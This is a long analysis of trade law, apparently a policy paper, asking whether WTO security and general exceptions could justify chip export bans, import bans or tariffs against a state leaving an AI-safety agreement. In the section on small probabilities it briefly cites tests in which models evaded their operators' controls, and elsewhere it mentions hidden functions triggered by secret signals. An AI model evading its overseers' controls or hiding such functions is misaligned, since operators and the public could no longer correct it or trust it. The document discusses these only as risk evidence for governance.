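The episode helps the participating states because it shows that the exception for military supplies can cover goods that pass through civilian hands before reaching the military. Belgium had suggested that the exception for war and emergencies was enough for Australia, but the other governments did not take up the idea, probably because they wanted to allow precautions before a crisis. However, a much larger share of iron went to military use then. Ikeda cites a Japanese plan from 1939 that assigned about 1.43 million tons of steel to the army and navy and 1.27 million to general civilian use. In the United States in 2010, defence took only 3% of the steel supply. Unless L's army buys a very large share of its AI chips, L's chip market will look more like the American steel market of 2010 than the Japanese one of 1939.

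### Three readings of the supply clause

On the narrow reading, a government may block only goods bound for an armed force. Czechoslovakia argued for this reading in its 1949 complaint against the United States, saying that practically everything could add to a country's war potential but that GATT mentions only military establishments. The words "traffic" and "purpose" support this reading, and so does the refusal to adopt Australia's first proposal. But a government that needed proof of each shipment's destination could stop very little, because armies do not publish their supply chains and can buy through intermediaries.

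The broad reading covers any good with military potential. An American official described the controls of 1949 in roughly these terms. This reading suits governments that fear a rival's technology in general, but it would cover nearly all trade, since cotton can become uniforms and trucks can carry soldiers. If military potential were enough, the words "for the purpose of" would have no effect, and the negotiators could have accepted Australia's text.

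Svetlicinii and Su propose a purpose test that falls between the two. It follows the two stages of a modern export control system. When a government puts a product on its control list, it must have evidence that the product has a possible military application. When it refuses a licence, it must have reason to believe that the particular shipment is likely to supply a military, directly or through others. It must have this information when it acts, and cannot look for it after another member has complained.

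The American defence in 1949 included an example. Exporters had applied to send ball bearings that they said were for farm machinery. American experts examined the specifications and concluded from the size, type and precision that the bearings were meant for aircraft or other military equipment. This gave officials a reason to refuse the shipment without an admission from the buyer.

A panel would probably choose something close to the purpose test, because that test gives effect to the word "purpose" without requiring proof that governments can rarely obtain. But the test may be weak in practice. A government can withhold intelligence under Article XXI(a), and Svetlicinii and Su expect that panels might then accept evidence that a product *could* serve a military, which would be close to the broad reading. A panel could limit this problem by asking for at least a public account of how officials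 decide on licences, which would not reveal their intelligence sources.

### Two disputes over chips

China brought the first WTO complaint about controls on AI chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced computing chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. On 12 December China requested consultations, the formal first step in a WTO dispute, and the case became DS615. China argued that the United States was restricting civilian goods to preserve its technological lead. It also said the American control list had about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under international arrangements.

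The United States replied in January 2023 that national security was a political matter which the WTO could not review. The US Trade Representative repeated this position when Taiwan asked to join the consultations. China expanded its complaint twice in 2023 and again in January 2025, after the United States announced further controls. In the latest version, China objected that American officials were to presume approval of licences for exports to other countries.

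The case had not gone to a panel when Jaffe wrote in 2026. China has continued to object outside the WTO. In June 2026, its commerce ministry called the American controls discriminatory (Yan, *China says US abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply chains*, 2026).

If a panel did hear the case, Jaffe thinks the United States would do better under heading (ii) than by arguing an emergency. Jaffe cites a 2024 Reuters report that the Chinese military had obtained Nvidia chips despite the ban, and concludes that even controls on chips below military grade would probably satisfy the supply clause. The Reuters report is good evidence that a military wants such chips and can get them through other buyers, but weaker evidence about any particular civilian order. Jaffe acknowledges that nobody can be certain how a panel would apply the clause.

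In 2019, Japan tightened export controls on three chemicals used to make chips and displays (fluorinated polyimide, photoresist and hydrogen fluoride), and Korea complained to the WTO that September in case DS590. The Korea Times' *Korea drops WTO trade complaint against Japan* (2023) describes the controls as apparent retaliation for Korean court rulings ordering Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour. Japan's minister maintained that the controls complied with WTO rules.

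The WTO established a panel on 29 July 2020. Asia Business Daily's *Korea-Japan Engage in Full-Scale Legal Battle Over Export Controls at WTO* reports Korea's argument that Japan's licensing caused unnecessary delays, uncertainty and costs. On 16 March 2023, during a thaw in relations, Japan's industry ministry announced that it would ease the controls because Korea's export control system had improved. It also reminded Japanese companies to check who would use the chemicals. Korea completed the withdrawal of its complaint a week later, and DS590 ended without any panel ruling, including on security exceptions.

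The timing of Japan's controls made its security explanation harder to believe, and the participating states could have the same problem. If they stop selling chips to L on the day it leaves the AI agreement, even though L's army is buying no more chips than before, L will say they are punishing its withdrawal. They would have a better answer if they had already refused chips to military buyers in other countries outside the agreement.

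### Three buyers in Country L

Suppose three buyers in L order the same commercial AI chips: the army, for its own data centre; a cloud company whose customers include the army; and a university. The readings of the supply clause give different results for these orders.

| Buyer | Narrow reading | Purpose test | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military data centre | Covered | Covered | Covered |
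| Cloud company that also serves the army | Covered for chips bought for army work | Covered if evidence links the order to the army | Covered |
| University | Not covered | Not covered without evidence of military use | Covered |

The army's order is easy to judge. The participating states could refuse it in all three versions of L's case, including version 1, because it is a direct supply to a military establishment. This is true even though the chips are ordinary commercial products and the army might use them for payroll.

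The cloud company is a harder case. Suppose it runs 50,000 chips, rents 10,000 of them to the army and now orders 20,000 more. If it placed the order just after signing a large army contract, a licensing official could reasonably infer a military purpose. If it is expanding a video service, the inference is weaker, although the company could move the army's work to the new chips within minutes. Ikeda gives the example of an official who blocks chips for a Netflix data centre out of personal dislike. Blocking that sale would have almost no connection with military supply. Most cloud companies would fall between Netflix and a regular military supplier.

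L could also argue that the cloud company does not supply the army with chips, because the chips stay in the company's building and the army only rents computing time. The iron ore in Australia's example, by contrast, would have become part of the weapons. No ruling settles this, but a panel would probably reject L's argument if the company had bought the chips to serve the army, since "indirectly" is a broad word and the army would benefit from the hardware.

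Heading (ii) fits the purpose of an AI agreement poorly, as the example of the university shows. If a university trained a model above the agreed limit, the other states might fear that nobody could control it, and that danger would be the same if L had no army. Svetlicinii and Su observe that heading (ii) does not cover the cybersecurity risks of AI unless a military uses the technology, and the same reasoning applies to a civilian accident. The participating states could rely on the supply clause only if they had evidence of a military connection, such as a contract to develop weapons software in the university's laboratory.

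Ikeda would relax the requirement for some goods. If a product could greatly change the military balance, a government might block its export even when the chance of its reaching an army was fairly low. Ikeda mentions high-level supercomputers as a possible example, which supports controlling AI chips. But Ikeda would also consider whether a product has few commercial uses, and AI chips have many. Military tension also matters, because an army that expects to fight will want more equipment. A panel that accepted this approach would give the participating states more freedom to ban exports in version 3, where L is in a military confrontation with one of them, than in version 1.

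The chip export ban also covers the equipment L would need to make its own chips. Australia had worried about factories that made war materials as only part of their output, and the other governments agreed to wording meant to cover them. A machine for a plant that makes chips for L's missiles would therefore probably qualify as a military supply. If the plant made only phone chips, the participating states would have to show that it was likely to start supplying the army.

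### Why a licence is easier to defend than a total ban

Suppose buyers in L order 100,000 AI chips a year, and 5,000 of these are for the army or its contractors. A total ban blocks 95,000 civilian chips to stop 5,000 military ones. If officials instead examine each order, they might refuse the 5,000 and another 10,000 that look suspicious, and approve the remaining 85,000. Both measures keep chips from L's army, but the design of the total ban suggests the participating states wanted to hold back L's whole AI industry. A panel would infer the aim from the design, so this difference could decide the case.

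Ikeda thinks a total ban can sometimes be justified. If a commercial chip is mainly useful for guiding missiles, most of the blocked sales will probably be military. A ban can also be reasonable when officials cannot tell military and civilian sales apart. Ikeda compares this with a country that bans exports of a common turtle because customs officers confuse it with an endangered one. The ban is sensible if both are regularly exported, but suspicious if the country exports 100,000 common turtles a year and only one endangered turtle.

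The participating states could argue that AI chips are this kind of case, because a buyer can hand them to the army after the inspection. The reports of Nvidia chips reaching the Chinese military support this argument. So would a policy in L like the Chinese one that Svetlicinii and Su describe, which encourages private companies to supply the army directly. In version 1, though, L still admits inspectors and leaves its chips under monitoring. The participating states could then find out who was using new chips, so they would have little reason to assume that every buyer would pass them to the army.

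A licensing system also produces the evidence that the purpose test requires, because each refusal leaves a record of what officials knew about the buyer when they decided. The American system is a rough model, with a published list of military end users and another of buyers whose identity officials could not verify. But officials must be willing to approve some applications. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have them presume denial for every state outside the agreement. If they nearly always followed that presumption, a panel would treat the system much like a ban.

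Licensing restricts exports, so it needs an exception to Article XI too. Ikeda argues that this exception should be easier to obtain than one for a ban, because an inspection is meant to find out whether a sale is military. A government could therefore require licences for a product even without enough evidence to ban it. Licensing can still do economic damage. Jaffe cites a study by Makioka and Zhang, which found that Japan's controls drastically cut its trade with Korea in the affected chemicals.

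The main weakness of military end-user licensing for an AI agreement is that it allows sales to civilian buyers. A company in L with no military customers could receive enough chips for a training run above the agreed limit. The participating states could make monitoring a condition of the company's licence. But if they refused the licence because the company planned a large training run, they would be acting against dangerous AI rather than military supply, and they would have to justify the refusal on some other ground.

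### Why AI chips do not count as fissionable materials

Heading (i), on fissionable materials, would suit the participating states much better, because it does not require a military purpose. A government can rely on it to refuse uranium to a civilian power company. Belfield's proposal follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty. One might argue that chips now play the role that uranium played in 1947, because they are scarce, hard to make and necessary for a dangerous technology.

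Chips do not fall under heading (i), though the comparison may be a good reason to control them. The heading covers fissionable materials, whose atoms can be split to release energy, and the materials from which they are derived, such as uranium ore. Silicon chips are neither. The three headings are a complete list, as Svetlicinii and Su note, so a panel cannot add a heading for another product that seems equally dangerous. Heading (i) also leaves out the chemicals that the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts, although governments in 1947 already knew how dangerous poison gas was.

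Heading (i) covers any action "relating to" these materials, so it might reach slightly beyond trade in the materials themselves. If a laboratory in L wanted chips to simulate uranium enrichment, a ban on that sale could relate to fissionable materials. That argument depends on the laboratory's work on uranium, so it would not extend to a ban on selling the same chips to a company that wanted to train a language model.

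## The general exceptions for public morals, life and health

The security exception might not let the participating states refuse AI chips to a civilian company in Country L, because that exception requires a military buyer or an emergency. Article XX, the general exceptions, requires neither, and its paragraphs on public morals and on life and health are much closer to an AI agreement's purpose. But panels examine measures far more closely under Article XX, because they decide for themselves whether a measure is necessary instead of leaving that to the government that imposed it.

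Defences under the general exceptions have almost never succeeded in over 30 years of WTO disputes, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *The World Trade Organization Rules Against Biden's Clean Energy Law* (2026). Two more failed in 2026: the United States' public morals defence in January and Türkiye's health and conservation defences in July.

### How a panel applies the necessity test

A panel considers an Article XX defence in two stages. It first asks whether the measure fits one of the lettered paragraphs, such as (a) for public morals or (b) for life and health. If it does, the panel turns to the chapeau, which concerns how the government treats different countries. A measure that fails the first stage has no defence under that paragraph, so the panel need not consider the chapeau.

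At the first stage for morals and health, the government's aim must fall under the paragraph, the government must have designed the measure for that aim, and the measure must be necessary. The WTO's *Panel Report* (2020) on American tariffs against China repeats the Appellate Body's definition of "necessary" from an earlier case about Korean beef. The word can mean anything from "indispensable" to merely "making a contribution", but a measure must be much nearer to indispensable to qualify. Panels weigh four factors to decide where a measure falls in this range.

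The first is the importance of the aim, because a panel accepts a measure more readily when its aim is more important. In a 2001 case about a French ban on asbestos, the Appellate Body called the preservation of human life vital and important in the highest degree, so an AI agreement's aim should count as very important. But panels have considerable freedom to describe an aim broadly or narrowly, as Bao (2026) shows in *Public Policy Defences in the Name of Security*. When Brazil gave a tax break to makers of digital television equipment, a panel accepted social inclusion as the aim, over the European Union's objection that any government could escape its duties by citing the public interest. In a later case, the EU said that its limits on palm oil fuel served the climate, biodiversity and public morals, but the panel described the aim more narrowly, as limiting emissions from changes in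 land use. The participating states would say that they were preventing an AI catastrophe, while L would say that they were discouraging withdrawal, which Article XX does not list.

Panels then look at how much the measure contributes to the aim. They require what the Appellate Body has called a genuine relationship of ends and means, and they set no fixed minimum contribution. A government can show the contribution with figures or reasoning, but it has to supply evidence.

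The third factor is how much the measure restricts trade. A tariff normally restricts trade less than a ban on the same product, but a tariff on many products can restrict it more than a ban on a few. Suppose L sells the participating states $100 billion of goods a year, and $3 billion of these contain AI trained in L. The product import ban would reduce trade by at most $3 billion a year. If the 25-point general tariff cut L's sales by a fifth, it would reduce trade by $20 billion.

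Finally, the complaining member may propose a measure that restricts trade less. The defending government must then show that this alternative is not reasonably available or would protect people less well. Each government chooses its own level of protection. In the asbestos case, Canada argued that France could have let builders use asbestos under safety rules. France wanted to end the risk altogether, and the Appellate Body agreed that France did not have to accept an alternative that left some of the risk in place.

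Panels consider the factors one by one and then together. An important aim therefore cannot justify a measure that does almost nothing to achieve it.

### Public morals and another state's AI

Panels define public morals as a community's or nation's standards of right and wrong conduct. They have accepted concerns about underage gambling, pornography, cruelty to animals and money laundering. Each member may apply its own values, but that member must show that its society holds the concern.

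Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, argue that the public morals exception can justify sanctions against states that use AI for racial profiling, surveillance or interference in foreign elections. A state might block imports to keep such technology away from its own public, or block exports to deprive the foreign programme of what it needs or to keep its own citizens from becoming complicit. They reason that concern about fundamental rights and national security exists in perhaps every major society, and that a government could prove it from its constitution or parliamentary records. They compare such sanctions with the EU's ban on seal products, where WTO adjudicators accepted that Europeans had moral objections to the way hunters killed seals.

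They also suggest that some sanctions might not need an exception, because consumers may see an AI product that undermines rights as different from one that does not. This argument would not help the participating states if their measures named L, because panels presume that goods are alike when a measure distinguishes between them only by origin.

The larger weakness is that Shang and Du assume the sanction would pass the necessity test and the chapeau, the steps where a defence is most likely to fail. The January 2026 ruling against the United States also casts doubt on their first step.

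That case concerned the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which gave clean energy projects a bonus tax credit if all their structural steel and iron, and a rising share of their other components, were American. The United States admitted that the bonus broke WTO rules. Its only defence was that the bonus protected American morals from China's conduct in renewable energy, which it said involved forced labour, theft, unfair competition and coercion. *The WTO's Reckoning with Clean Energy Incentives* (Galbraith and Wu, 2026) reports that the panel accepted moral norms against forced labour and theft but not the broader norms against unfair competition and coercion. Zhou's *Talk the Talk and Walk the Walk* explains that American law prohibited only some of the competitive behaviour that the United States complained about. The panel also held that economic and security concerns were not moral ones.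 China had submitted evidence that the United States was itself using subsidies and executive orders to pursue dominance in energy, AI and semiconductors. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that this evidence cast doubt on a "broad and unitary public moral" against such behaviour.

The panel then found that Congress had not designed the bonus to protect morals. Neither the law nor its regulations mentioned morals, and the ministers and senators who promoted the law had talked about supply chains, energy security and manufacturing. A project built with Chinese steel lost the bonus but still received the basic credit, which is hard to reconcile with moral disapproval. Even under the strictest threshold, up to 45% of manufactured components could come from China. Steel from allies that shared the American objection to forced labour did not count towards the bonus either.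 The defence failed at this point, so the panel did not consider whether the bonus was necessary to protect morals.

The United States appealed, so the report has not been adopted. The panel may have been too strict about design. The Appellate Body had earlier asked only whether a measure was "not incapable" of protecting morals, and in a 2016 case about Colombian tariffs on textiles it reversed a panel that had ended its analysis too soon. A panel in L's case might therefore go on to the necessity test even if it doubted the participating states' motives. Evidence about motives would still matter in the necessity test, because the panel would have to identify the measure's aim before weighing it.

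The participating states would start with better evidence than the United States had. If they make it a crime at home to train AI above the agreed limit, they can show that they apply the same standard to themselves. An exemption for their own military laboratories would weaken that claim. They would also need to state, in the agreement's preamble and in parliamentary debates, that such training is wrong because it puts people's lives at risk. If they cited only national security, a panel might treat the concern as a security matter, as the 2026 panel did.

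The moral objection would have to be to L's training of AI, because L left the agreement lawfully. In version 1, L keeps every safeguard, so the participating states could condemn only its departure. In version 2, where L trains AI above the limit, the public morals exception offers them one advantage. The Appellate Body held in the seal case that a government relying on public morals need not prove a risk. The panel would have to decide only whether people in the participating states sincerely thought it wrong to build a system like L's, not whether the system was dangerous.

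### The missing link between a tariff and its moral aim

The general tariff resembles the American duties that a WTO panel reviewed in US – Tariff Measures (2020). In 2018 the United States put 25% duties on a first list of Chinese goods worth about $34 billion a year, and later extended them to a second list. It said China was acquiring American technology through theft and coercion, contrary to American standards of right and wrong. The panel accepted that these standards could in principle count as public morals.

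The parties then disagreed about how the duties served public morals. The United States argued that the duties would raise the cost of China's practices until China gave them up, and that a Chinese policy meant to benefit the country's whole economy called for a broad response. China replied that a measure to protect public morals must target goods that themselves embody the offence. The European Union also found the connection between the duties and public morals too indirect.

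The panel declined to choose between these positions in the abstract. It asked why duties on these particular goods would protect American morals and did not get a satisfactory answer. American officials had said that the goods on the first list benefited from Chinese industrial policy, but they gave no evidence. They had removed products whose loss might disrupt the American economy and ranked the rest by their effect on consumers. *WTO Panel Rules Against U.S. Claim that Tariffs on Chinese Goods* (2021), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, adds that importers could later win exemptions if a product was hard to find outside China or the duty would harm them. These exemptions fit poorly with a moral justification, because a product tainted by theft is still tainted when nobody else makes it. The second list also included goods beyond those linked to the practices in the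 government's own report.

The United States also said that the duties had led China to negotiate. But it told the panel that the practices were continuing, which made the duties look less effective. The United States appealed the panel's report in October 2020, and the WTO has never adopted it.

A tariff on all of L's goods would avoid the need to choose products, but it would have no link to any product. The participating states would have to prove that economic pressure works, perhaps with evidence that L had restored a safeguard after an earlier threat. The panel left room for such proof because it did not rule out that duties could protect morals. But if the participating states then exempted L's batteries because their own carmakers needed them, they would invite the same criticism that the United States received.

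### A danger to life that begins abroad

Paragraph (b) covers measures to protect human life, which an AI system that could kill people would threaten. The danger can be global, since, as Australia (2025) noted in a submission on Türkiye's duties, panels have accepted that measures against climate change can fall under this paragraph.

Türkiye's defence shows how hard it can be to connect a duty to such a danger. Türkiye had put additional duties on electric vehicles and some hybrids, and China complained. According to *WTO: China wins dispute over Turkiye's duties on EVs* (Kanth, 2026), Türkiye argued that the duties would protect its carmakers, which would help build charging stations. More drivers would then buy electric vehicles, and carbon emissions would fall. The panel found that Türkiye had not backed these claims with facts or shown that importing electric vehicles created a risk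 that emissions would rise or fail to fall. Caixin's *Business Brief (July 30): WTO Backs China in Turkey EV Tariff Dispute* (2026) reports that China urged Türkiye to correct its measures as soon as possible.

In February the Roosevelt Institute argued that the United States would have done better to defend its clean energy law as a health or conservation measure. That may be right, but Türkiye's defeat suggests that panels are sceptical of any environmental argument that depends on protecting local manufacturers from competition.

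The ruling also poses a problem for the participating states, because the panel looked for a risk created by imports, and L's AI could be just as dangerous if nobody abroad bought L's goods. The participating states would have to show either that the goods themselves were dangerous or that selling them helped L to train dangerous systems.

It is unsettled whether a state may use Article XX against something that happens in another country. The text does not say whose life or health a member may protect. In 1991 a GATT panel read paragraph (b) as limited to life within the importing country's jurisdiction, but the GATT parties never adopted its report. In 1998 the Appellate Body reviewed an American ban on shrimp caught by methods that killed sea turtles. It avoided the question because the turtles migrated through American waters, which it considered a sufficient connection. It also observed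 that measures under Article XX commonly make market access depend on the exporting country's policies, so the participating states' wish to change L's behaviour should not disqualify their measures.

The participating states would have a closer connection to the danger than in the shrimp case. If a system in L could shut down hospitals across the border, the people at risk would live in the participating states and only the source would be abroad. The EU's limits on palm oil fuel are a good comparison because they responded to land clearing in other countries that added to global warming. The participating states' claim would be weaker if they wanted to protect only L's own population.

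An earlier case about EU energy rules suggests how a state could prove a threat from a foreign government. The rules required national regulators to refuse approval to a foreign-controlled gas network operator unless it showed that it would not endanger the energy supply. According to Bao, the panel reasoned that a foreign government might have a motive to disrupt the supply, that it might be able to make the operator do so, and that the operator might obey against its own commercial interest. The panel thought there was a "real and true" possibility that all three would occur together, and the rule passed the necessity test.

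The same could be said of an AI company in L whose government might order it to hide a harmful function in its products. However, the EU relied on the exception for public order in the treaty on services, and GATT's paragraph on public morals does not mention public order. The case would therefore help the participating states most if they banned AI services from L. If they banned goods, they could use similar reasoning, but they would have to link the hidden function to a danger to life. A function that only copied customers' passwords would be unlikely to qualify.

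### Small probabilities and disputed science

AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In 2023 hundreds of them signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, while others thought the danger remote. A panel would not have to decide who was right, because the Appellate Body said in the asbestos case that a government may rely in good faith on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources, and does not have to quantify the risk.

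The comparison has limits. Doctors had seen asbestos kill people for decades, and Canada and France disagreed mainly about whether careful use was safe. No AI system has caused a catastrophe of the kind an AI agreement is meant to prevent, so the participating states would need evidence of how L's system could cause one, such as tests in which a comparable model evaded its operators' controls or helped to design a pathogen. In a 2007 case about Brazil's ban on imported retreaded tyres, the Appellate Body accepted that a government may reason from hypotheses if evidence supports them. It also acknowledged that some measures, including those against climate change, may take years to show results.

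Suppose the participating states' experts estimate a 1-in-1,000 chance that L's next training run will lead to a disaster that kills 10 million people. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths, more than most product bans could prevent. L could object that this reasoning would justify any trade measure, because a government can always imagine a larger disaster.

Under the necessity test, a terrible danger makes the aim more important, but it does not make a measure more effective. If the chip export ban halved the chance of disaster, it would save 5,000 lives on average, and a panel might accept a severe restriction on trade. If a duty on L's shirts left L's training plans unchanged, it would save nobody, however many people the disaster could kill. The participating states would therefore need evidence from AI researchers about the danger and from economists or chip specialists about the measure.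 Türkiye failed on the facts about its measure, although nobody disputed that climate change was serious.

### Laws, treaties and natural resources

Paragraph (d) permits measures necessary to secure compliance with laws or regulations that are themselves consistent with GATT. The participating states might argue that their penalties secure L's compliance with the limits in the AI agreement. But L is no longer bound by those limits, and even if it were, the argument would fail under the 2006 ruling in Mexico – Soft Drinks.

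Mexico put a 20% tax on soft drinks containing sweeteners other than cane sugar, which mainly hurt American corn syrup producers. It said the United States had broken its promise under the North American Free Trade Agreement to let in Mexican sugar and had then obstructed that agreement's dispute procedure. Mexico argued that the tax was necessary to make the United States comply.

The Appellate Body held that "laws or regulations" means rules in the domestic law of the member relying on the exception. These can include a treaty that the member has made part of its own law, but not another state's treaty obligations. The examples in paragraph (d), such as customs enforcement and patent protection, are all matters of domestic law. Where the drafters wanted an exception for international agreements, they wrote one explicitly, as in paragraph (h) for commodity agreements. The Appellate Body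 was also concerned that Mexico's reading would require WTO panels to decide whether states had broken non-WTO treaties. A panel in L's case would face the same problem if it had to interpret the AI agreement.

The participating states could try to get round this ruling by writing the agreement into their own law, but that law would itself have to be consistent with GATT. A statute charging L 25 points more would fail this test. A ban on selling products that contain uncertified AI, wherever the AI was trained, may pass if it treats foreign and domestic products equally, and customs officers could then enforce it at the border. The states would still have to show that border enforcement was necessary. Türkiye required importers of electric vehicles to own service stations and run a call centre to get an import permit, and it defended this as a way to enforce consumer law. Kanth reports that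 the defence failed because Türkiye had not shown why each requirement was necessary for imports when it enforced the rules for domestic vehicles through fines.

Paragraph (g) covers measures relating to the conservation of exhaustible natural resources. Adjudicators have read it broadly enough to include sea turtles and clean air, but neither human safety nor a stock of AI chips is a natural resource. L's data centres use a great deal of water and electricity, but a measure that serves conservation only incidentally does not qualify, as Australia recalled in the Türkiye case. If the participating states relied on this resource use, paragraph (g) would also require them to restrict their own use of the resource.

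### The three measures under the necessity test

In version 2, the participating states could rely on paragraph (b), or on public morals if their record supported it. The three measures would have quite different chances of qualifying for these exceptions.

| Measure | Contribution to the aim | Trade cost | Milder alternative L could propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tariff | Indirect, through economic pressure | Affects all of L's exports | Restrict only chips and AI products |
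| Chip export ban | Direct, because L needs chips to train AI | Total, but for one industry | Sell chips under monitoring |
| Product import ban | Direct where the AI could cause harm, otherwise indirect | Limited to goods that contain L's AI | Test products, or ban only AI from uninspected data centres |

The product import ban fits Article XX better than the general tariff because the banned goods are themselves connected to the aim. A self-driving car with software from L could injure people in the importing country, whereas the general tariff also covers goods such as shirts, which pose no such danger. On the moral argument, buying the car also helps fund the training that the public condemns, much as buying sealskin helps fund the hunt. Even China's strict position in the 2020 case, that a moral measure must target goods that embody the offence, would allow a ban on such cars. L could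 also propose the ban as a milder alternative to the tariff, since it affects far less trade and is more closely connected to the danger.

But the ban may be too broad. A small model in a washing machine endangers nobody, and if it was trained far below the limit, there is no moral objection to it either. L would propose banning only AI from companies that exceed the limit or refuse inspection. The participating states could answer that testing may not reveal a hidden function that activates only on a secret signal. A panel might accept the broad ban under the plausibility test, but under the necessity test the states would probably have to limit it to products in which such a function could do serious harm.

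They would also have to be consistent. If they banned cars with AI from L but accepted cars with equally uncertified AI from a friendly country, a panel might doubt that safety was the aim even before it reached the chapeau.

The chip export ban could pass the necessity test in version 2, even for sales to a civilian company or a university, but much would depend on whether L accepted monitoring. If L refused inspectors, the participating states could argue that they had no milder way to find out how L was using the chips. If L offered to admit inspectors, a panel would ask why the states could not sell the chips on that condition. In version 1 such monitoring is already in place, so a total ban would be very hard to defend as necessary.

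## Treating leavers, members and states that never joined differently

If Country L trained AI above the agreed limit, the participating states might persuade a panel that a ban on chip exports or a narrow ban on product imports was necessary to protect life. They would still have to satisfy the chapeau, the opening paragraph of Article XX. Their hardest task would be explaining why a state that left the AI agreement should face heavier restrictions than one that never joined.

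### What the chapeau forbids

Under the chapeau, a member may not apply a measure in a way that amounts to "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" or to "a disguised restriction on international trade". In its 1998 ruling on American shrimp imports, the WTO Appellate Body read these words as three separate prohibitions, on arbitrary discrimination, unjustifiable discrimination and disguised restrictions. Vidigal and Donoghue (2025), in *Trade Commitments, Legitimate Regulation, and Extraterritoriality*, observe that adjudicators have concentrated on discrimination and have not examined the ban on disguised restrictions in substance.

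The first American draft of Article XX, in 1946, did not include the conditions now in the chapeau. The Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg objected that governments often misused health rules to protect their own producers, and the United Kingdom proposed wording close to the present text. The Appellate Body describes the chapeau's purpose as preventing abuse of the exceptions. A panel has to balance one member's right to use an exception against the other members' right to trade.

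A panel can compare an exporting country with another exporting country or with the importing country. In a 1996 case about gasoline standards, the United States said that a stricter rule would have cost its own refiners too much, but it had apparently ignored the costs to foreign refiners. The participating states would face a similar problem if they penalised L for training models that they let their own companies train.

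### Treaty membership as a condition or as evidence

The chapeau forbids discrimination only between countries where the same conditions prevail, so the participating states might argue that belonging to the AI agreement is itself a condition. On this view, conditions in L differ from those in a participating state, so the chapeau does not require equal treatment.

"Conditions" can cover many circumstances. In the Türkiye case on electric vehicles, Australia said a panel decides which ones matter by looking at the paragraph of Article XX that the government relies on and the rule it broke. One possible condition was China's large share of the world's electric vehicle production. Australia suggested that this share was more likely to count the more closely it related to duties meant to protect health or the climate.

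If the participating states rely on the paragraph about human life, the relevant conditions are those that affect the danger to life, such as which AI models a state trains and whether inspectors can see them. Two states with the same data centres and the same inspectors pose about the same danger today, even if they have signed different treaties.

Membership can still be good evidence of how a state will behave, because a participating state must give notice before ending inspections, while L could end them without notice. One could therefore argue that the treaty is a relevant condition because it makes the safeguards last. But the condition would then be the durability of the safeguards, and L could match that without rejoining, for example by signing a separate inspection agreement with the same twelve months' notice. If the participating states refused to consider such an agreement,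 they would find it hard to argue that durability was their concern.

They would also have to prove that the conditions differ. In the seal products case, the European Union pointed out that Inuit communities in Greenland had better-developed marketing structures than those in Canada. The WTO Appellate Body held that the EU had not explained why this difference mattered and treated the conditions as the same.

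### The American shrimp ban

US – Shrimp is the closest precedent for a trade ban that depends on each country's rules. Section 609, an American law of 1989, banned imports of shrimp caught with equipment that could harm sea turtles. The United States already required its own trawlers to use turtle excluder devices, which let turtles escape from the nets. Other countries could keep exporting trawled shrimp to the United States if American officials certified them, and to be certified they usually had to require the devices too. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

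The ban passed the first stage of Article XX because it was closely related to conserving turtles, but it failed the chapeau. The Appellate Body first objected that the ban was too rigid. Section 609 called only for a programme "comparable" to the American one, but in practice officials checked whether a country required the devices and ignored anything else it did to protect turtles. The Appellate Body said that a member may apply a single standard throughout its own territory but may not use an embargo to make other members adopt essentially the same programme without considering their different conditions.

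The US import ban excluded shrimp caught with turtle excluder devices if the trawlers fished in the waters of an uncertified country. Excluding this shrimp did nothing for turtles, and the Appellate Body concluded that the United States was more concerned with changing other governments' policies than with protecting turtles. The AI scheme proposed by Trager and colleagues has the same weakness, because it would certify whole states rather than products.

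The United States had also treated countries unequally in negotiations. It concluded a turtle convention with countries in the Americas in 1996, but proposed no agreement to the four complainants until after the worldwide ban had begun that May. Fourteen countries in the Caribbean and western Atlantic had three years to introduce the devices and received more help with the technology. Other countries had four months, although India alone had about 47,000 mechanised nets. The short deadline resulted from an American court ruling, but the Appellate Body held that a state is responsible for the acts of its courts.

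The certification procedure also gave a country no formal chance to answer objections, no written reasons and no appeal. A country learned that officials had refused its application only by finding its name missing from a published list. The Appellate Body found the discrimination both arbitrary and unjustifiable, but stressed that members may protect endangered species and that the fault lay in how the United States had done so.

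The United States kept Section 609 but issued new guidelines in 1999. A country could now qualify without the devices if its own programme protected turtles equally well. Officials had to consider differences in fishing conditions, explain a preliminary refusal and invite a response. They also had to take account of a country's wider efforts, including protecting nesting beaches and participating in international turtle agreements, so treaty membership became one piece of evidence among several. Shrimp caught with the devices could enter even from uncertified countries.

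Malaysia challenged the new version and lost in 2001. The WTO Appellate Body held that the United States could demand a programme "comparable in effectiveness" to its own, because each country could then choose methods that suited its conditions. Malaysia had not applied for certification, so it could not show that the United States would treat it unfairly.

Malaysia also argued that the United States had to conclude an agreement before it could restrict imports. The Appellate Body disagreed, because that requirement would have let any country in the talks veto the measure by refusing to sign. The United States had to make a serious effort to negotiate one, comparable to its effort in the Americas. By then it had circulated a draft outline to governments around the Indian Ocean and in South-East Asia, attended several conferences and helped to fund the talks, which had produced a memorandum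 of understanding. The ban remained lawful only as long as these efforts continued.

Malaysia feared that a powerful member could offer to negotiate over its own standard, wait for the talks to fail and then impose the standard anyway. This worry is fair, and the ruling only partly addresses it. Merely inviting L to rejoin on the old terms would not count as negotiation, but the participating states would not have to give up their safety standard to reach a deal.

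### Tyres from Mercosur and seals from Greenland

Brazil banned imports of retreaded tyres, which are used tyres with new tread. They wear out sooner than new ones, and piles of waste tyres catch fire and breed mosquitoes that carry disease. Uruguay challenged the ban under the rules of Mercosur, the South American trade bloc, and won. Brazil then exempted its Mercosur partners but still kept out European tyres.

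The ban itself passed the necessity test. The first-instance panel also accepted the exemption, since Brazil was obeying a binding ruling and few exempt tyres came in. The WTO Appellate Body reversed the finding on the exemption in 2007. It agreed that obeying a tribunal is not capricious, but held that a rational decision can still be arbitrary if the reason for it is unrelated to the measure's aim. The Mercosur ruling had nothing to do with health, and the exemption worked against the ban's purpose, "to however small a degree", because a tyre from Uruguay is as bad for health as one from Europe.

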